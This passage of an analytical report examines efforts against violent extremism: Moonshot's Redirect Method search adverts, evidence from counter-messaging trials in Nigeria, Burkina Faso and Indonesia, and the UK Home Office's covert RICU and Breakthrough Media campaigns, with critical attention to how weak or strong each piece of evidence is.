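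Kolbe's comparison suggests a way around the last objection. Everyone who consents could get the usual mentoring, and a lottery could decide who also gets support at home. Nobody would lose help they would otherwise get, and the police could keep the most dangerous people out of the trial. The lottery would make the two groups similar on average, including in how much they want to change.

Before starting, the researchers would publish the outcomes they planned to count, such as renewed contact with an extremist group, new referrals and arrests. To ask about attitudes to violence, they could use interviewers who did not report to the police and did not know who had received the extra support. They would also have to count people who dropped out. Channel's reviews at 6 and 12 months would supply some of the data.

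Such a trial would need only about 120 people in each group if the extra support cut the share of clients who renew contact with extremists from 30% to 15%. It would show whether home support adds something to mentoring, but not whether mentoring works better than no help, and contact with extremists is only a rough stand-in for violence. The same design could test ideological sessions. When a panel was unsure whether clients needed these sessions, all of them would get practical help and a lottery would decide who also saw a specialist like Ali.

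In Britain, the Home Office would have to agree to a trial of Channel. Under the *Channel duty guidance*, panel members and intervention providers take part in outside research only in exceptional circumstances. The study must fill a gap in the evidence that the Home Office considers a priority, have a strong design and come from a team with a good publication record. A well-planned trial could meet all these conditions.

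## The Redirect Method: advertising to people who search for extremist material

The Redirect Method responds to what people type into a search engine, and those running the campaign usually don't learn who the searchers are. Channel and the Aarhus team, by contrast, work with a particular person after someone has reported a concern about him. Jigsaw, a technology incubator owned by Google's parent company, developed the Redirect Method in 2015 and 2016 with Moonshot CVE, a London company that works against violent extremism. The program is unrequested, at least at the start, because the searcher was looking for something else.

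Radicalisation Awareness Network's *The Redirect Method* lists three parts: signs of risk (usually keywords), the adverts they trigger, and the content behind the adverts. In 2017, for example, an American might have searched Google for "how to join ISIS". Moonshot had bought advertising space for such searches, so its advert could appear above the ordinary results, which were unchanged. Clicking it opened a YouTube playlist that began with a short trailer. Moonshot's co-founder Vidhya Ramalingam said in NBC News' *Google-backed startup uses internet ads to counter online extremism* that the trailer "looks and feels like the kind of content they were looking for". The videos after it argued against ISIS. One was a TED talk in which a former jihadist explained why killing is not the answer.

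Moonshot and its partners made the adverts and trailers but took the other videos from YouTube. The first playlists contained 116 videos by imams, citizen journalists, ISIS defectors and others, according to *Disrupting ISIS Recruitment Online* (Brookings Institution, 2016), a transcript of the method's public launch. Some of the creators had never meant to campaign against ISIS.

### Choosing the keywords

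Jigsaw's team interviewed former members and supporters of ISIS to find out what sympathizers search for. Yasmin Green, then Jigsaw's head of research and development, said at the launch that Arabic speakers who oppose the group call it the derogatory "Daesh", while sympathizers use a respectful word meaning "the state". The team also targeted searches for slogans and the names of ISIS media outlets, reasoning that people who only wanted news would go to the BBC or CNN.

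A later American campaign tried to leave out people who were merely curious. Its advert appeared when someone searched for "Turner Diaries PDF", but not when they searched only for *The Turner Diaries*, a race-war novel that white supremacists admire. The Washington Institute's *The Search for Extremism* describes the PDF search as showing a clear intent to consume the content. The search does show that intent, but a historian or journalist writing about the book also needs a copy.

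Even a well-chosen keyword will mostly reach people who are not sympathizers if sympathizers are rare. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 100,000 sympathize with white supremacists, and half of them search for a PDF of an extremist book. If only 1 percent of the other residents search for it, for a class or out of curiosity, they make up 999 of the 1,049 searchers. Fewer than 5 percent of the people who see the advert are then sympathizers, even though a sympathizer is 50 times as likely to search for the book.

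The mistake does the historian little harm, since he only sees an irrelevant advert. It would harm him much more if someone treated the search as evidence against him, which Slate's *The Limits of Redirection* (2016) considered an easy next step. Moonshot concedes in *Countering Radicalization to Violence in Ontario and Quebec* that a Google search does not reveal a person's intent. The company says it uses only anonymous data. But during the 2020 US election campaign, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that fights antisemitism, shared insights from Moonshot's search data in briefings for police and other officials (ADL, 2021). Moonshot published the data by county, which is very different from giving the police names, but few of the people searching can have expected their searches to be used this way.

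The keywords in that campaign ranged from "how to make a molotov cocktail" to "Proud Boys shirt" and "qanon plan to save the world". The Radicalisation Awareness Network's list of uses for the method now also includes disinformation and irregular migration. People looking for a way to cross a border without papers may be in danger from smugglers, but they are not extremists in any ordinary sense.

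### The first campaigns

The pilot adverts ran for eight weeks in early 2016, in English and Arabic. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Google aims to disrupt the Islamic State propaganda machine* counts 95 different adverts. Green said at the launch that the pilot had reached 320,000 people, who had watched more than half a million minutes of video, which *Slate* worked out at about a minute and a half per person. She acknowledged that Jigsaw could not tell how many people had wanted to join ISIS and then stayed home because of the campaign.

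The next campaign, in the United States, also covered the violent far right. Moonshot ran it with Jigsaw and the Gen Next Foundation, which funds such projects. Axios' *‘Redirecting' extremists away from radical content* (2018) reported that the strategy "worked on 1,300 people out of 56,000 attempts", but these people had only clicked on an advert.

From May to November 2019, Moonshot and the ADL ran adverts in every county of the United States. They used 85,327 keywords related to Islamist extremism and only 17,134 related to white supremacism, but the white supremacist searches produced over 4,000 clicks and the Islamist ones just over 500. The number of keywords is evidently a poor guide to how many people will search for them.

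### What clicks can and cannot measure

An impression is one showing of an advert, and the click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions. For the white supremacist searches in 2019, ADL's *“Redirect Method” Yields Valuable Insights for Countering Online Extremism* reports 179,684 impressions and 4,295 clicks, which is a click-through rate of 2.4 percent. Someone who searches ten times can account for ten impressions, so neither number is a count of people.

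In 2018 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein's case study of the method. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019), the click-through rate was 3.2 percent for adverts against violent jihadism, the same as the average for advertising campaigns, and 2.2 percent for those against the far right. After clicking, people watched for an average of 10 to 59 seconds, depending on the playlist. Helmus and Klein concluded that the adverts could reach people searching for violent extremist material and get clicks at about the same rate as other adverts. They had no data on whether the videos changed anyone's beliefs or behavior.

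Even the comparison with ordinary adverts depends on the choice of average. Axios called the earlier American campaign 20 percent more effective than the average Google search advert. The campaign's click-through rate was 2.3 percent, so that average must have been about 1.9 percent. RAND used an average of 3.2 percent, which would put the same campaign below average. Retailers can also check whether a click led to a sale, and the campaign had no equivalent measure.

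Watch time has a similar problem. People who searched for white supremacist material in 2019 watched 5,509 minutes of video, or about 77 seconds per click. According to the Washington Institute's account, which is based on a discussion with Ramalingam and a director at the ADL, some of them may have been "hate watching". Ross Frenett, Moonshot's other co-founder, had noticed in the pilot that even people who gave a video a thumbs-down often watched to the end and went on to the next one. He took this as a sign that they were willing to engage, though they may also just have enjoyed disagreeing.

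In August 2019, while the campaign was running, a gunman who had posted a white nationalist manifesto attacked a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. Impressions for white supremacist searches then rose by 104 percent and clicks by 59 percent, so the click-through rate fell by about a fifth. The ADL suggested that the adverts may have reduced the gunman's influence on other extremists, but one would expect such a fall if many of the new searchers were following the news and had no interest in the adverts. Watching time for one playlist more than tripled, so some people did pay attention, but nobody knows who they were.

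In 2016, Frenett had promised a better test. It would have compared groups that Moonshot had targeted with similar groups it had not, to see which consumed less extremist material a year later. Experiments that show counter-messages to volunteers can measure changes in attitude, but volunteers may react quite differently from someone who is trying to join ISIS.

### YouTube's own version

In July 2017 YouTube built the method into its search function. YouTube announced that it would show people who searched for certain keywords a playlist of videos debunking extremist recruiters' claims. It planned to update the keywords with machine learning and to judge success by how much people engaged with the videos.

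The Counter Extremism Project, an advocacy group that wants platforms to remove all terrorist content, tested this in early 2018 with six searches related to Islamist extremism. In *Google's Redirect Program*, the group reported that 53 of the 710 videos it reviewed contained propaganda or glorified extremism and only 15 could count as counter-narratives. In an email to supporters, it said that it reviewed another 649 videos in August 2018 and was four times as likely to find extremist material as counter-narratives.

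These unfavorable ratios are hard to interpret because the first review covered about 118 videos per search, and hardly anyone scrolls that far. One playlist at the top of the page could matter more than dozens of videos near the bottom. More seriously, the reviewers found no counter-narratives for two of the terms that Google had named as targets, which suggests that the feature was not working reliably. They also read the 80 comments under one counter-narrative video. Almost all used pro-ISIS rhetoric, and several pointed out the US State Department's logo on the account that had uploaded the video.

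### From videos to support services

During the pilot, Moonshot also tried adverts that asked people whether they felt anxious, depressed or hopeless. Frenett said that in some instances people searching for extreme ISIS content were three times as likely as the general population to click on them, which he thought indicated that these people really do have mental health problems. In the next American campaign, Axios reported, people searching for extremist material clicked on mental health adverts 48 percent more often than a control group, and those searching for the most violent content 115 percent more often. Mental health problems are a plausible explanation, but people who search for this material might also click more on adverts in general. Showing both groups an advert for something unrelated, such as car insurance, would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

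Facebook adopted the idea in May 2019, when it began showing Americans who searched the site for white supremacist terms a link to Life After Hate. In September 2019 it began showing Australians a link to Exit Australia, which former extremists founded. Gizmodo Australia reported 191 keywords, including "heil hitler" and the name of the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen. Users saw a notice that their search terms might be associated with dangerous groups and individuals, with a link to find out more. Facebook showed the notice 57,523 times between November 2019 and March 2020. Users clicked the link 2,288 times, and 25 people went on to have a conversation with one of the organizations. Moonshot, which evaluated the pilot under a contract with Facebook, judged it broadly successful (*Facebook Redirect Programme*).

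Moonshot has since run similar campaigns of its own. In Canada it advertised counseling to people looking at violent far-right material or content by "incels", men who blame women for their lack of a sexual partner. Of the 22 people who contacted a counselor, four registered and stayed in touch for several months. In New Zealand it runs a government-supported program with RISE, a charity that tries to prevent family violence. Moonshot's *Somewhere Trusted to Turn* reports a headline figure of 2.7 million offers of support between March and December 2025, but most of those adverts were aimed at parents, teachers and others who might be worried about someone. The table leaves them out.

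| Campaign | Times shown | Clicks | Website visitors | People who made contact | Showings per contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, US and Australia, 2019–20 | 57,523 | 2,288 | not given | 25 | about 2,300 |
| Canada, 2021–22 | 44,508 | not given | 786 | 22 | about 2,000 |
| New Zealand, 2025 | 178,717 | 4,174 | 759 | 8 | about 22,300 |

These small numbers do not by themselves mean the campaigns failed. Many of the people who saw the adverts were probably students, reporters or bored teenagers who needed no help. One of the Canadian clients had spoken of violent impulses and later found what Moonshot calls positive alternatives. An advert that prevents even one attack is worth a great deal of money. The services also could not have handled many clients at once. The team in Ontario heard from 15 people over the whole pilot and said it could not have supported them all if they had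 texted on the same day.

It is harder to tell whether the adverts brought in people who would not otherwise have looked for help. As with an exit hotline, those who make contact may already have been close to leaving. Moonshot could test this by advertising in a randomly chosen half of counties and comparing how many people from each half contact the service. This would raise fewer ethical problems than a trial of mentoring, because people in the other counties could still call.

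The New Zealand campaign also shows that the method has moved well beyond arguing against ISIS. Nearly half the clicks on its Google adverts came from people searching for graphic violence. Searches related to gangs had the highest click-through rates, particularly searches for merchandise and imagery of a gang called the Mongrel Mob. A counselor who helps such a person with loneliness or debt may never discuss an ideology, and once the person has asked for that help, the program is no longer unsolicited.

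Alastair Reed, Jack Springett-Gilling and Ellie Rogers describe the same shift toward counseling, employment and mental health services in VOX-Pol's *Where next for online P/CVE?* (2026). They think redirection solves a problem of earlier campaigns, which struggled to reach people while they were looking for extremist material, but that its impact is much harder to establish than its reach. Governments and platforms have adopted redirection without waiting for better evidence. Meta's *Expanding Counterspeech Initiatives Into Pakistan and the UK* (2022) announced that Facebook would put a link to support at the top of the results when people in either country searched for extremist material. RAND's 2018 study was still among the exhibits when an Australian inquiry into antisemitism took evidence on online extremism in June 2026, according to the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social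 Cohesion's *Hearing Day 2* (2026).

### How open the adverts are

The pilot's adverts were deliberately ambiguous. International Business Times UK's *Google has a plan to stop aspiring Isis recruits* quotes two of them, "Is ISIS Legitimate?" and "Want to Join ISIS?" Frenett said at the launch that nobody in the target audience would click on an advert giving reasons not to join. The most successful adverts looked as if they might lead to good ISIS content. Some had click-through rates above 10 percent, while some of the duller ones were below 1 percent. One video was so ambiguous that a few viewers asked in the comments whether it was an advert for ISIS.

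Moonshot says this differs from bait-and-switch advertising, in which people click on one thing and get another, because its videos respond to the arguments in the material people were looking for. The videos do address the advertised subject, but a person who clicks on "Want to Join ISIS?" expects a different answer from the one he gets. The videos themselves persuade rather than manipulate, because he can see what they argue and stop watching. But the advert is mildly manipulative, because it gets him to the videos by letting him believe something false.

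Green defended the campaign on the grounds that it gives people more information. Former ISIS recruits she had met in Iraq told her they had thought they were going to fight for their rights, but ISIS then took away their passports and phones. She added that anyone can use the same advertising tools. That is not quite true, since Google bans terrorist adverts, as she confirmed when the moderator asked. Google therefore decides who may use the method.

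*Slate* accepted that putting people off ISIS is good. It objected to the secrecy, because people are "being influenced, but not told how or by whom". It pointed out that anyone with money could use the same technique to steer people away from Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton or climate science. The technique would presumably work inside a chatbot as well. Frenett shared part of this worry. He said the political center had moved in various countries, so some of what used to count as work against extremism was now simply politics, and his company should stay away from it.

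Facebook was more open. It told people that their search had triggered the notice, and it linked to an organization whose purpose was easy to see. About 4 percent of the notices led to a click, a higher rate than RAND found for the ambiguous adverts, although a Facebook notice and a Google advert are too different for a firm comparison. The New Zealand adverts are accurate in offering a free and confidential conversation, but someone who searches for gore videos and sees "Feeling overwhelmed?" may not realize that the search triggered the advert.

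Moonshot could test how much openness reduces clicks by showing all searchers the usual advert but adding, for half of them, a line that discloses who paid for it and that their search triggered it. If the click-through rate hardly changed, there would be no good reason to leave the line out. A sharp drop would suggest that many people had clicked only because they did not know what the advert was for.

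## Whether counter-messages change beliefs or conduct

A counter-message works if it makes the people who see it less willing to justify violence, leads them to post hateful material less often, or keeps them out of a group they would otherwise have joined. One of these changes can happen without the others. The usual measure for Moonshot's adverts is clicks, which don't show whether any of these changes happened.

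GIFCT is a forum where technology companies, governments and charities work together against terrorist use of the internet. Its *Content-Sharing Algorithms, Processes, and Positive Interventions Working Group Part 2* (2021) notes that practitioners sometimes confuse reaching an audience with affecting it. Often they can't tell whom they have reached. One campaign used satirical cartoons to address people drawn to radical Islamism, but its organizers struggled to distinguish them from people who were simply upset about the suffering in Syria.

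Asking viewers what they think is better, but only if some of them hold views the message is meant to change. *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns* (Treacy, Reed and Glazzard, 2024) describes a test in which ten Somali Americans watched a video of a former ISIS member. None of the ten found terrorist groups appealing, and their questionnaire answers did not change significantly. The researchers who ran the test still called the video effective at protecting people against recruitment.

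### Thirty evaluations of real campaigns

Treacy and colleagues searched for every public English-language evaluation of a real media campaign against violent extremism. They found 30, covering 25 campaigns, 21 of which addressed Islamist or jihadist extremism. Most evaluations counted views, likes and similar metrics, often alongside an analysis of comments. Only four randomly assigned people to a campaign or a control group. Treacy and colleagues rated 21 of the 30 as low quality, eight as moderate and one as high. They thought the conclusions of 14 evaluations went beyond the results or did not match them.

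Three evaluations directly measured attitudes to extremism or extremist groups. Two found no significant difference, and in the third one message helped and another did harm. None of the 30 evaluations was designed to measure behavior. Treacy and colleagues still see good reasons to believe that counter-messaging can play an important role. The results they tallied give little support to that belief but do not refute it, because poor studies can miss real effects.

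The one high-quality evaluation was Bilali's 2022 trial of a radio drama in Burkina Faso, with 2,904 people from 132 villages. In randomly chosen villages, participants listened for an hour a week over 12 weeks, before the drama went on air. Afterwards they were slightly less willing to justify violence than participants in the other villages, with average scores of 1.42 and 1.47 respectively (p = 0.04, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4 times in 100). About 63.3 percent of the listeners intended to work with the police, compared with 57.8 percent in the other villages. The two groups did not differ in their attitudes to extremism itself. The participants probably knew which group they were in, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Twelve hours of drama is also much more exposure than an advert provides.

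RAND's *Evaluating Programs That Counter Violent Extremism* describes a similar trial of a radio talk show in northern Nigeria, in which the control group listened to Premier League soccer. According to Treacy and colleagues, the talk show made listeners more likely to think it important to be a role model but had almost no other significant effects.

### Young Indonesians on Facebook

RAND also tested a social media campaign in Indonesia that the organization Search for Common Ground ran with American government money. For *Countering Violent Extremism in Indonesia*, Bodine-Baron, Marrone and colleagues recruited young people on Facebook and randomly assigned them to two groups. For two months, one group saw weekly posts promoting tolerance, free speech and the rejection of violence, and the other saw ordinary adverts and public service campaigns. Participants answered surveys at the start,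 halfway through, at the end and five weeks later.

Few answers differed significantly between the groups. At the last survey, people who had seen the campaign were more in favor of promoting inclusivity on social media, but outside events may explain the difference. On two questions, about living in separate communities and judging people by their appearance, the campaign moved answers in the wrong direction. Participants understood one of its two messages and found the other confusing. RAND called the campaign partially successful and acknowledged the negative effects.

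Neither the good results nor the bad ones are very reliable. The sample shrank from 1,579 people to 940, and some of the data looked false. The campaign had also already been running on social media, so members of the control group could have seen it, which would make any real effect look smaller.

Permono and El Ghifari (2026) argued in *Beyond Counter Narratives* that counter-narratives were not enough in Indonesia and that the authorities should rely more on prosecution. The RAND trial fits the first claim but has no bearing on the second, since nobody in it faced prosecution.

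### Celebrity videos and ethnic hatred in Nigeria

The largest trial took place on X in Nigeria and measured what people posted. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, tested a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities encouraged people to treat others better. The researchers used a language model to score over 1.7 billion posts for hatefulness, then selected accounts that had posted, reposted or liked at least two posts attacking Nigerian ethnic groups within 19 months. Of these accounts, 73,136 were still active and accessible. The researchers registered their main outcomes before analyzing the data, which made it harder to choose flattering ones later.

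If a person who sees the video influences friends in the control group, the two groups become more alike and the effect looks smaller than it is. The researchers therefore sorted the accounts into 4,253 clusters of people who often mentioned one another and assigned whole clusters at random. They then switched each person's assignment with 18 percent probability. This left some people in the control group with many contacts who were due to get the adverts and others with few, so the researchers could check whether the effect spread from person to person.

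Between November 29, 2023 and April 17, 2024, X showed the adverts more than 900,000 times. They reached only 45.8 percent of the treatment group, or 17,650 people, who saw them about 50 times each on average.

| Outcome during the campaign | Change relative to the control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All hateful posts | −2.5% | 0.032 |
| Original hateful posts | −1.3% | 0.033 |
| Hateful reposts | −2.6% | 0.021 |
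| All posts, hateful or not | −4.6% | 0.03 |

The 2.5 percent drop is an average across everyone in the treatment group, including the majority who never got an advert. If the adverts affected only the 45.8 percent they reached, the drop among those people was about 5.5 percent (2.5 divided by 0.458), or about 38 hateful posts instead of 40. Roughly three quarters of the effect persisted from May to August 2024, after the adverts had stopped.

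The last row of the table makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a user would have made 1,000 posts, 40 of them hateful. With the average changes for the treatment group, he makes 954 posts, of which 39 are hateful. The hateful share barely changes, from 4.0 to 4.1 percent. He may have accepted the celebrities' message and stayed out of arguments, or he may have tired of the repeated adverts and used X less. The control group got no substitute advert, so the trial can't separate these explanations. Either way, fewer hateful posts are better for the people he would have insulted.

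The campaign reduced hateful posts by 3.2 percent among users whose earlier posts had been less hateful than the median, but Jahani and colleagues found no significant effect among the more hateful half. This does not prove that the two halves responded differently, but it gives no reason to expect a large effect on committed racists.

The researchers found no sign that the effect spread among the participants, who seldom reposted one another. They did find an effect on hateful reposts of 400 other accounts, whose posts the participants had often shared before the campaign. For each additional percentage point of an account's audience in the treatment group, hateful reposts of its content fell by 2.9 percent among participants and 2.1 percent among people outside the trial. Jahani and colleagues think X's ranking system showed these posts to fewer people once treated users stopped sharing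 them.

If that is right, a campaign can limit a hateful account's reach without persuading its owner. The researchers calculate that hateful reposts of these accounts fell by about 53 percent on average. That figure is less certain than the 2.5 percent, because they scaled it up from the effect of one percentage point of exposure to the exposure the accounts actually had. The result for people outside the trial also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.075).

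The trial is good evidence that adverts can slightly reduce hateful posting for months. It doesn't show whether they reduce extremism, in the sense of support for political violence, because users could qualify for the sample by liking two ethnic insults, and the researchers did not ask anyone about violence or count recruits to armed groups. A language model classified posts as hateful or not, so a user who switched to subtler insults might have been counted as improved.

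### People who stop posting or move elsewhere

Facebook has run an experiment on an audience closer to the one that worries governments. Saltman, Kooti and Vockery (2023), in *New Models for Deploying Counterspeech*, used A/B testing, in which a platform shows different things to comparable groups of users and compares what they do next. The users were engaging with Islamist terrorist content, so unlike the ten Somali Americans, many of them presumably had views that a counter-message could change. The test also measured behavior, whereas most evaluations of counter-messages measure only reach and engagement. But Facebook sees mainly what people do on Facebook, so a man who stops sharing ISIS videos there may have lost interest or may be sharing them somewhere else.

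*Countering Violent Extremism and Radical Rhetoric* (Mitts, 2021), a study in *International Organization*, found that ISIS sympathizers in the United States moved elsewhere online after counter-extremism activities took place near them. Mitts combined the locations of sympathizers on Twitter with detailed records of where the activities took place. After the activities, nearby sympathizers expressed less support for ISIS, changed their profile pictures and screen names, and encouraged their followers to move to Telegram, an encrypted network the public could not view.

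A count of pro-ISIS tweets alone would have suggested success. Mitts concludes that the sympathizers were avoiding detection and had not been deradicalized. The study was not a randomized trial, and organizers may have chosen places where the police were also paying more attention, which could have made sympathizers cautious anyway. Still, a loss of interest in ISIS would not easily explain the new screen names and invitations to Telegram.

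The same thing could have happened in Nigeria, but it is less likely there. Unlike a counter-extremism event in their own town, a video of celebrities gives people little reason to think that someone is watching them.

### How a counter-message could backfire

When counter-messages backfire, the usual explanation is reactance, the resistance people feel when someone challenges their beliefs or tells them what to think. An ISIS supporter who sees a government-funded video against the group might defend his views more firmly.

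The best direct test is a 2023 trial by Bélanger and colleagues, which Treacy and colleagues include in their review. It tested two messages from the Sawab Center, which the American and Emirati governments fund, with 2,009 Sunni Muslims in four Arab countries. People who saw a message presenting ISIS as an enemy of education scored lower on Islamic extremism than the control group (p = 0.01), but those who saw a message about extremism's effect on young minds and the importance of family values scored higher (p = 0.02).

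This is weak evidence of backfiring. The effects were small, and the researchers did not measure anyone's views beforehand. They compared two messages with a control group on at least seven measures, making at least 14 comparisons. If neither message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, 14 comparisons would have about an even chance of producing at least one result below p = 0.05. Reactance also does not explain the bad result well. In the review's table of findings, people who saw the harmful message showed less reactance than the control group, although the review elsewhere describes the reactance results as mixed.

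A message could also do harm by reminding people of what it opposes. That might explain the Indonesian result, since posts about bringing divided communities together also remind readers of the divisions. RAND's data are too poor to test this.

Some campaigns give their opponents material to use against them. *Say No to Terror*, a campaign in the Middle East whose sponsor was unknown, got 954,000 likes on Facebook, but 60 percent of the comments on its YouTube videos were negative, and many expressed anger or mistrust about who was behind it. People made 359 parody videos, which drew almost 400,000 views, but nobody measured whether the parodies made anyone more sympathetic to terrorism. In another study in the review, YouTube's recommendations could lead from some counter-messages to extremist videos within two clicks. That study used a profile with no viewing history, so real users may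 have seen different recommendations.

Publicly answering abuse can also hurt the people it is meant to help. *Combating the Harassment of Online Activists in Authoritarian Settings* (Ferrali and Larreguy, 2024) reports an experiment that a nonprofit ran under an authoritarian government. When the nonprofit publicly defended activists against online harassment, the activists became less active, probably because they feared retaliation. Private messages of support made them more active. Neither approach affected the harassers. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (USC Viterbi, 2024) reports that polite replies to hateful posts likewise had little or no effect on how much people took part in hate forums.

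A large backlash among ordinary viewers is unlikely, since the average effect in the stronger trials, in Burkina Faso and Nigeria, was small and in the intended direction. These trials provide much less evidence about committed supporters, who were at most a small part of either sample. An average can also hide harm. If the Sawab Center's two messages really had opposite effects, an evaluation that combined them could have found no effect and given the center no reason to withdraw the harmful one.

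## Government campaigns that hide their source

Between 2013 and 2016, Help for Syria ran stalls at British universities that advised new students on raising money and aid for Syrians. More than 10,000 students talked to the staff, and none of them knew that the stalls belonged to a government program meant to keep young Muslims from traveling to Syria. People who clicked on Moonshot's ambiguous adverts could soon see that the videos argued against ISIS, but the students had no comparable way to discover that they were talking to the government.

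### The Home Office and Breakthrough Media

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, set up the Research, Information and Communications Unit (RICU) in 2007 as part of Prevent. Middle East Eye's *How a book on Cold War propaganda inspired British counter-terror campaign* reports that some officials wanted to recreate the Information Research Department, a secretive anti-communist body created in 1948. They had read about it in *Who Paid the Piper?*, a history of how British and American agencies covertly recruited writers and artists against the Soviet Union. Some at RICU used the book as a manual, although it warns against such propaganda.

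RICU gave much of its work to Breakthrough Media, a London communications company. Breakthrough produced films, websites and leaflets, and worked with Muslim community groups, which passed its messages on. The campaigns targeted British Muslims aged 15 to 39, particularly men.

Two investigations made this public in the same week of May 2016. The Guardian's *Revealed* drew on internal documents from RICU and Breakthrough. CAGE, a group that campaigns against counterterrorism policies it considers unjust, published the other, *We are Completely Independent* (Hayes and Qureshi, 2016).

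### What the documents show

Documents that The Guardian saw show that Breakthrough designed and ran Help for Syria for RICU and the Foreign Office, to influence young Muslims' conversations and make them less eager to travel. The campaign sent leaflets to 760,000 homes and, according to Middle East Eye, reached about 1.1 million Facebook users a week. Neither number measures how many people stayed home because of the campaign.

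Community groups told The Guardian that they had the final say over their own material. But in one of the documents, Breakthrough suggested consulting the groups at several stages and leaving final approval to RICU, and a former employee said that the government did have the final say. If so, the government in effect co-authored these campaigns as well as sponsoring them.

Breakthrough said privately that it hid RICU's involvement because it thought that the audience was highly unlikely to believe anything from the state, and that exposure would hurt the campaigns and the Home Office's reputation. New employees had to sign nondisclosure agreements, and the company offered to wipe its hard drives after delivering work.

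Hayes and Qureshi's best evidence comes from someone who had worked for one of the charities that Help for Syria promoted. Help for Syria had approached the charity and offered free publicity. Everything it produced with the charity's logo had to tell people to help from Britain and not go to Syria. The charities grew tired of this line and complained at a meeting, where Breakthrough's team leader said that the next phase depended on "private funders". When the charities asked who the funders were, Breakthrough said it was not allowed to tell them. This is one unnamed person's account, but it fits the documents, and it means that Breakthrough misled its partners as well as the public.

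### What critics infer

Other claims rest on weaker evidence. Hayes and Qureshi found that the websites of Help for Syria and two other campaigns used the same name servers as Breakthrough's own site. They argued that this was unlikely to be a coincidence because the world has 75 million servers. But hosting companies put many unrelated customers on one server, so a coincidence is much more likely than that number implies. The three matches are still suggestive, but at most they indicate who built the sites, not who paid for them or approved the text.

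*Return to Somalia*, a pair of documentaries from 2013, is about young people of Somali descent who moved to Somalia. Hayes and Qureshi also link the films to a Home Office decision that October to treat the country as safe for returning refugees. RICU had given officials talking points about the diaspora going home, so the suspicion is reasonable. But Breakthrough acknowledged making the films, and Hayes and Qureshi could not establish who funded them.

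The Transnational Institute's article *Going global*, by the team behind the CAGE report, lists 12 campaigns that had "some kind of support" from the Home Office, RICU or Breakthrough. That wording covers everything from a campaign the government designed to a group that hired the same film company. The article's claim that nobody had informed Parliament is too strong. The CAGE report itself cites parliamentary committee reports that describe a network of community groups and give RICU's budget up to 2010–11, so Parliament knew that the unit existed and roughly what it did, although the public reports did not identify the individual campaigns.

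### The government's defense

A senior official told The Guardian, "All we're trying to do is stop people becoming suicide bombers." The Home Office said it was proud to support organizations that challenged ISIS. It said it had to build these relationships away from the media because the work involved sensitive issues and vulnerable communities. Its guiding principle was whether an organization was happy to talk publicly about its own work. It also pointed out that it had mentioned RICU in publications and in Parliament. One former minister thought it naive to suggest the government could deliver such messages openly. Another, who broadly supported RICU, thought the deception could damage trust between the government and Muslims.

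The guiding principle makes sense for a small charity that already opposed ISIS and wanted help with a film, but not for Help for Syria, which the government's contractor ran. The charities that Help for Syria promoted could not decide whether to disclose the government's role because nobody had told them about it.

### What has come out since

RICU grew after the disclosures. Middle East Eye reported that its Home Office funding rose from £3.66 million in 2008–09 to £16.1 million in 2017–18, and also reported on its work with the British Council in Tunisia, Morocco and Lebanon. Statement's *How the UK Government Tries to Control the Narrative*, a critical article from 2026, gives more examples. In 2014, after ISIS murdered the British aid worker Alan Henning, *The Sun* printed a front-page picture of a woman in a Union Jack hijab. The picture was described in internal documents as a RICU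 "product". In 2016, the unit secretly paid for a boy band to tour schools with songs against radicalization. Officials have refused, on national security grounds, to release information about RICU's part in a radio drama.

The newest allegations are much less certain. *Secret UK government unit pushes propaganda to undermine mass immigration, radical Islam* (2026), an article in the conservative American outlet Human Events, relays claims an anonymous source made to the *Daily Mail*. The source said that RICU had told police in Northern Ireland how to make anti-immigration protesters look like thugs, and that it helped victims' families write public statements. His evidence for the second claim was that the statements usually have a similar tone, but grieving families who want to prevent riots might well sound alike without help.

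### An American campaign that carried its sponsor's name

The US State Department tried the open approach with "Think Again, Turn Away", a campaign launched in late 2013 that argued with jihadists on Twitter under the department's own name. In 2014 it released a mock recruitment video, "Welcome to the Islamic State Land", which combined footage of crucifixions and bombed mosques with sarcastic travel advice, including a line telling recruits they would not need a return ticket. Comedians mocked the video, and critics complained that the Twitter account was giving jihadists attention. The campaign ended in 2017.

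This experience helps explain why officials prefer other messengers. An ISIS sympathizer is unlikely to take advice from the American government, and the department's logo gave him an easy reason to ignore the message. But the campaign also used gore and sarcasm and started arguments with people who were already committed, so nobody can tell how much the logo contributed to the failure. Hiding the sponsor does not reliably prevent distrust, as the angry comments on *Say No to Terror* showed.

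A government that lacks credibility can give a respected imam a publicly disclosed grant to make his own film, so the failure doesn't show that the sponsor has to be secret either.

### Objections to hiding the source

People use the source of a message to judge it, especially when they cannot check its claims. If aid charities tell a young man that he can do more for Syrians by raising money in Britain than by going there, he has good reason to listen. They know about aid work and, unlike the Home Office, have no obvious stake in whether he travels. Breakthrough hid RICU's role because it expected the audience to discount the message otherwise. Withholding information that the audience would have used to judge the message is manipulation, even if every sentence in the leaflets was true.

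A defender of RICU could answer that distrust also misleads people. A man who dismisses everything the government says may ignore a warning that would save his life. *Families Matter*, a film that Hayes and Qureshi say RICU funded, features three families with relatives who went to Syria, and their grief is real even if the Home Office paid for the film. This answer works for honest testimony, but it does not excuse the false impression that several such campaigns can create together. Five websites from five Muslim groups look like five independent judgments, but if one office approved them all, they are closer to a single judgment.

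Citizens also cannot hold the government to account for a campaign they don't know it is behind. According to The Guardian, Breakthrough privately described one aim of its work for RICU as promoting "a reconciled British Muslim identity", which goes well beyond stopping suicide bombers. Many Muslims, and probably many other voters, would want to debate whether the government should promote any version of a religious identity, but they could not object to a policy they had never heard of.

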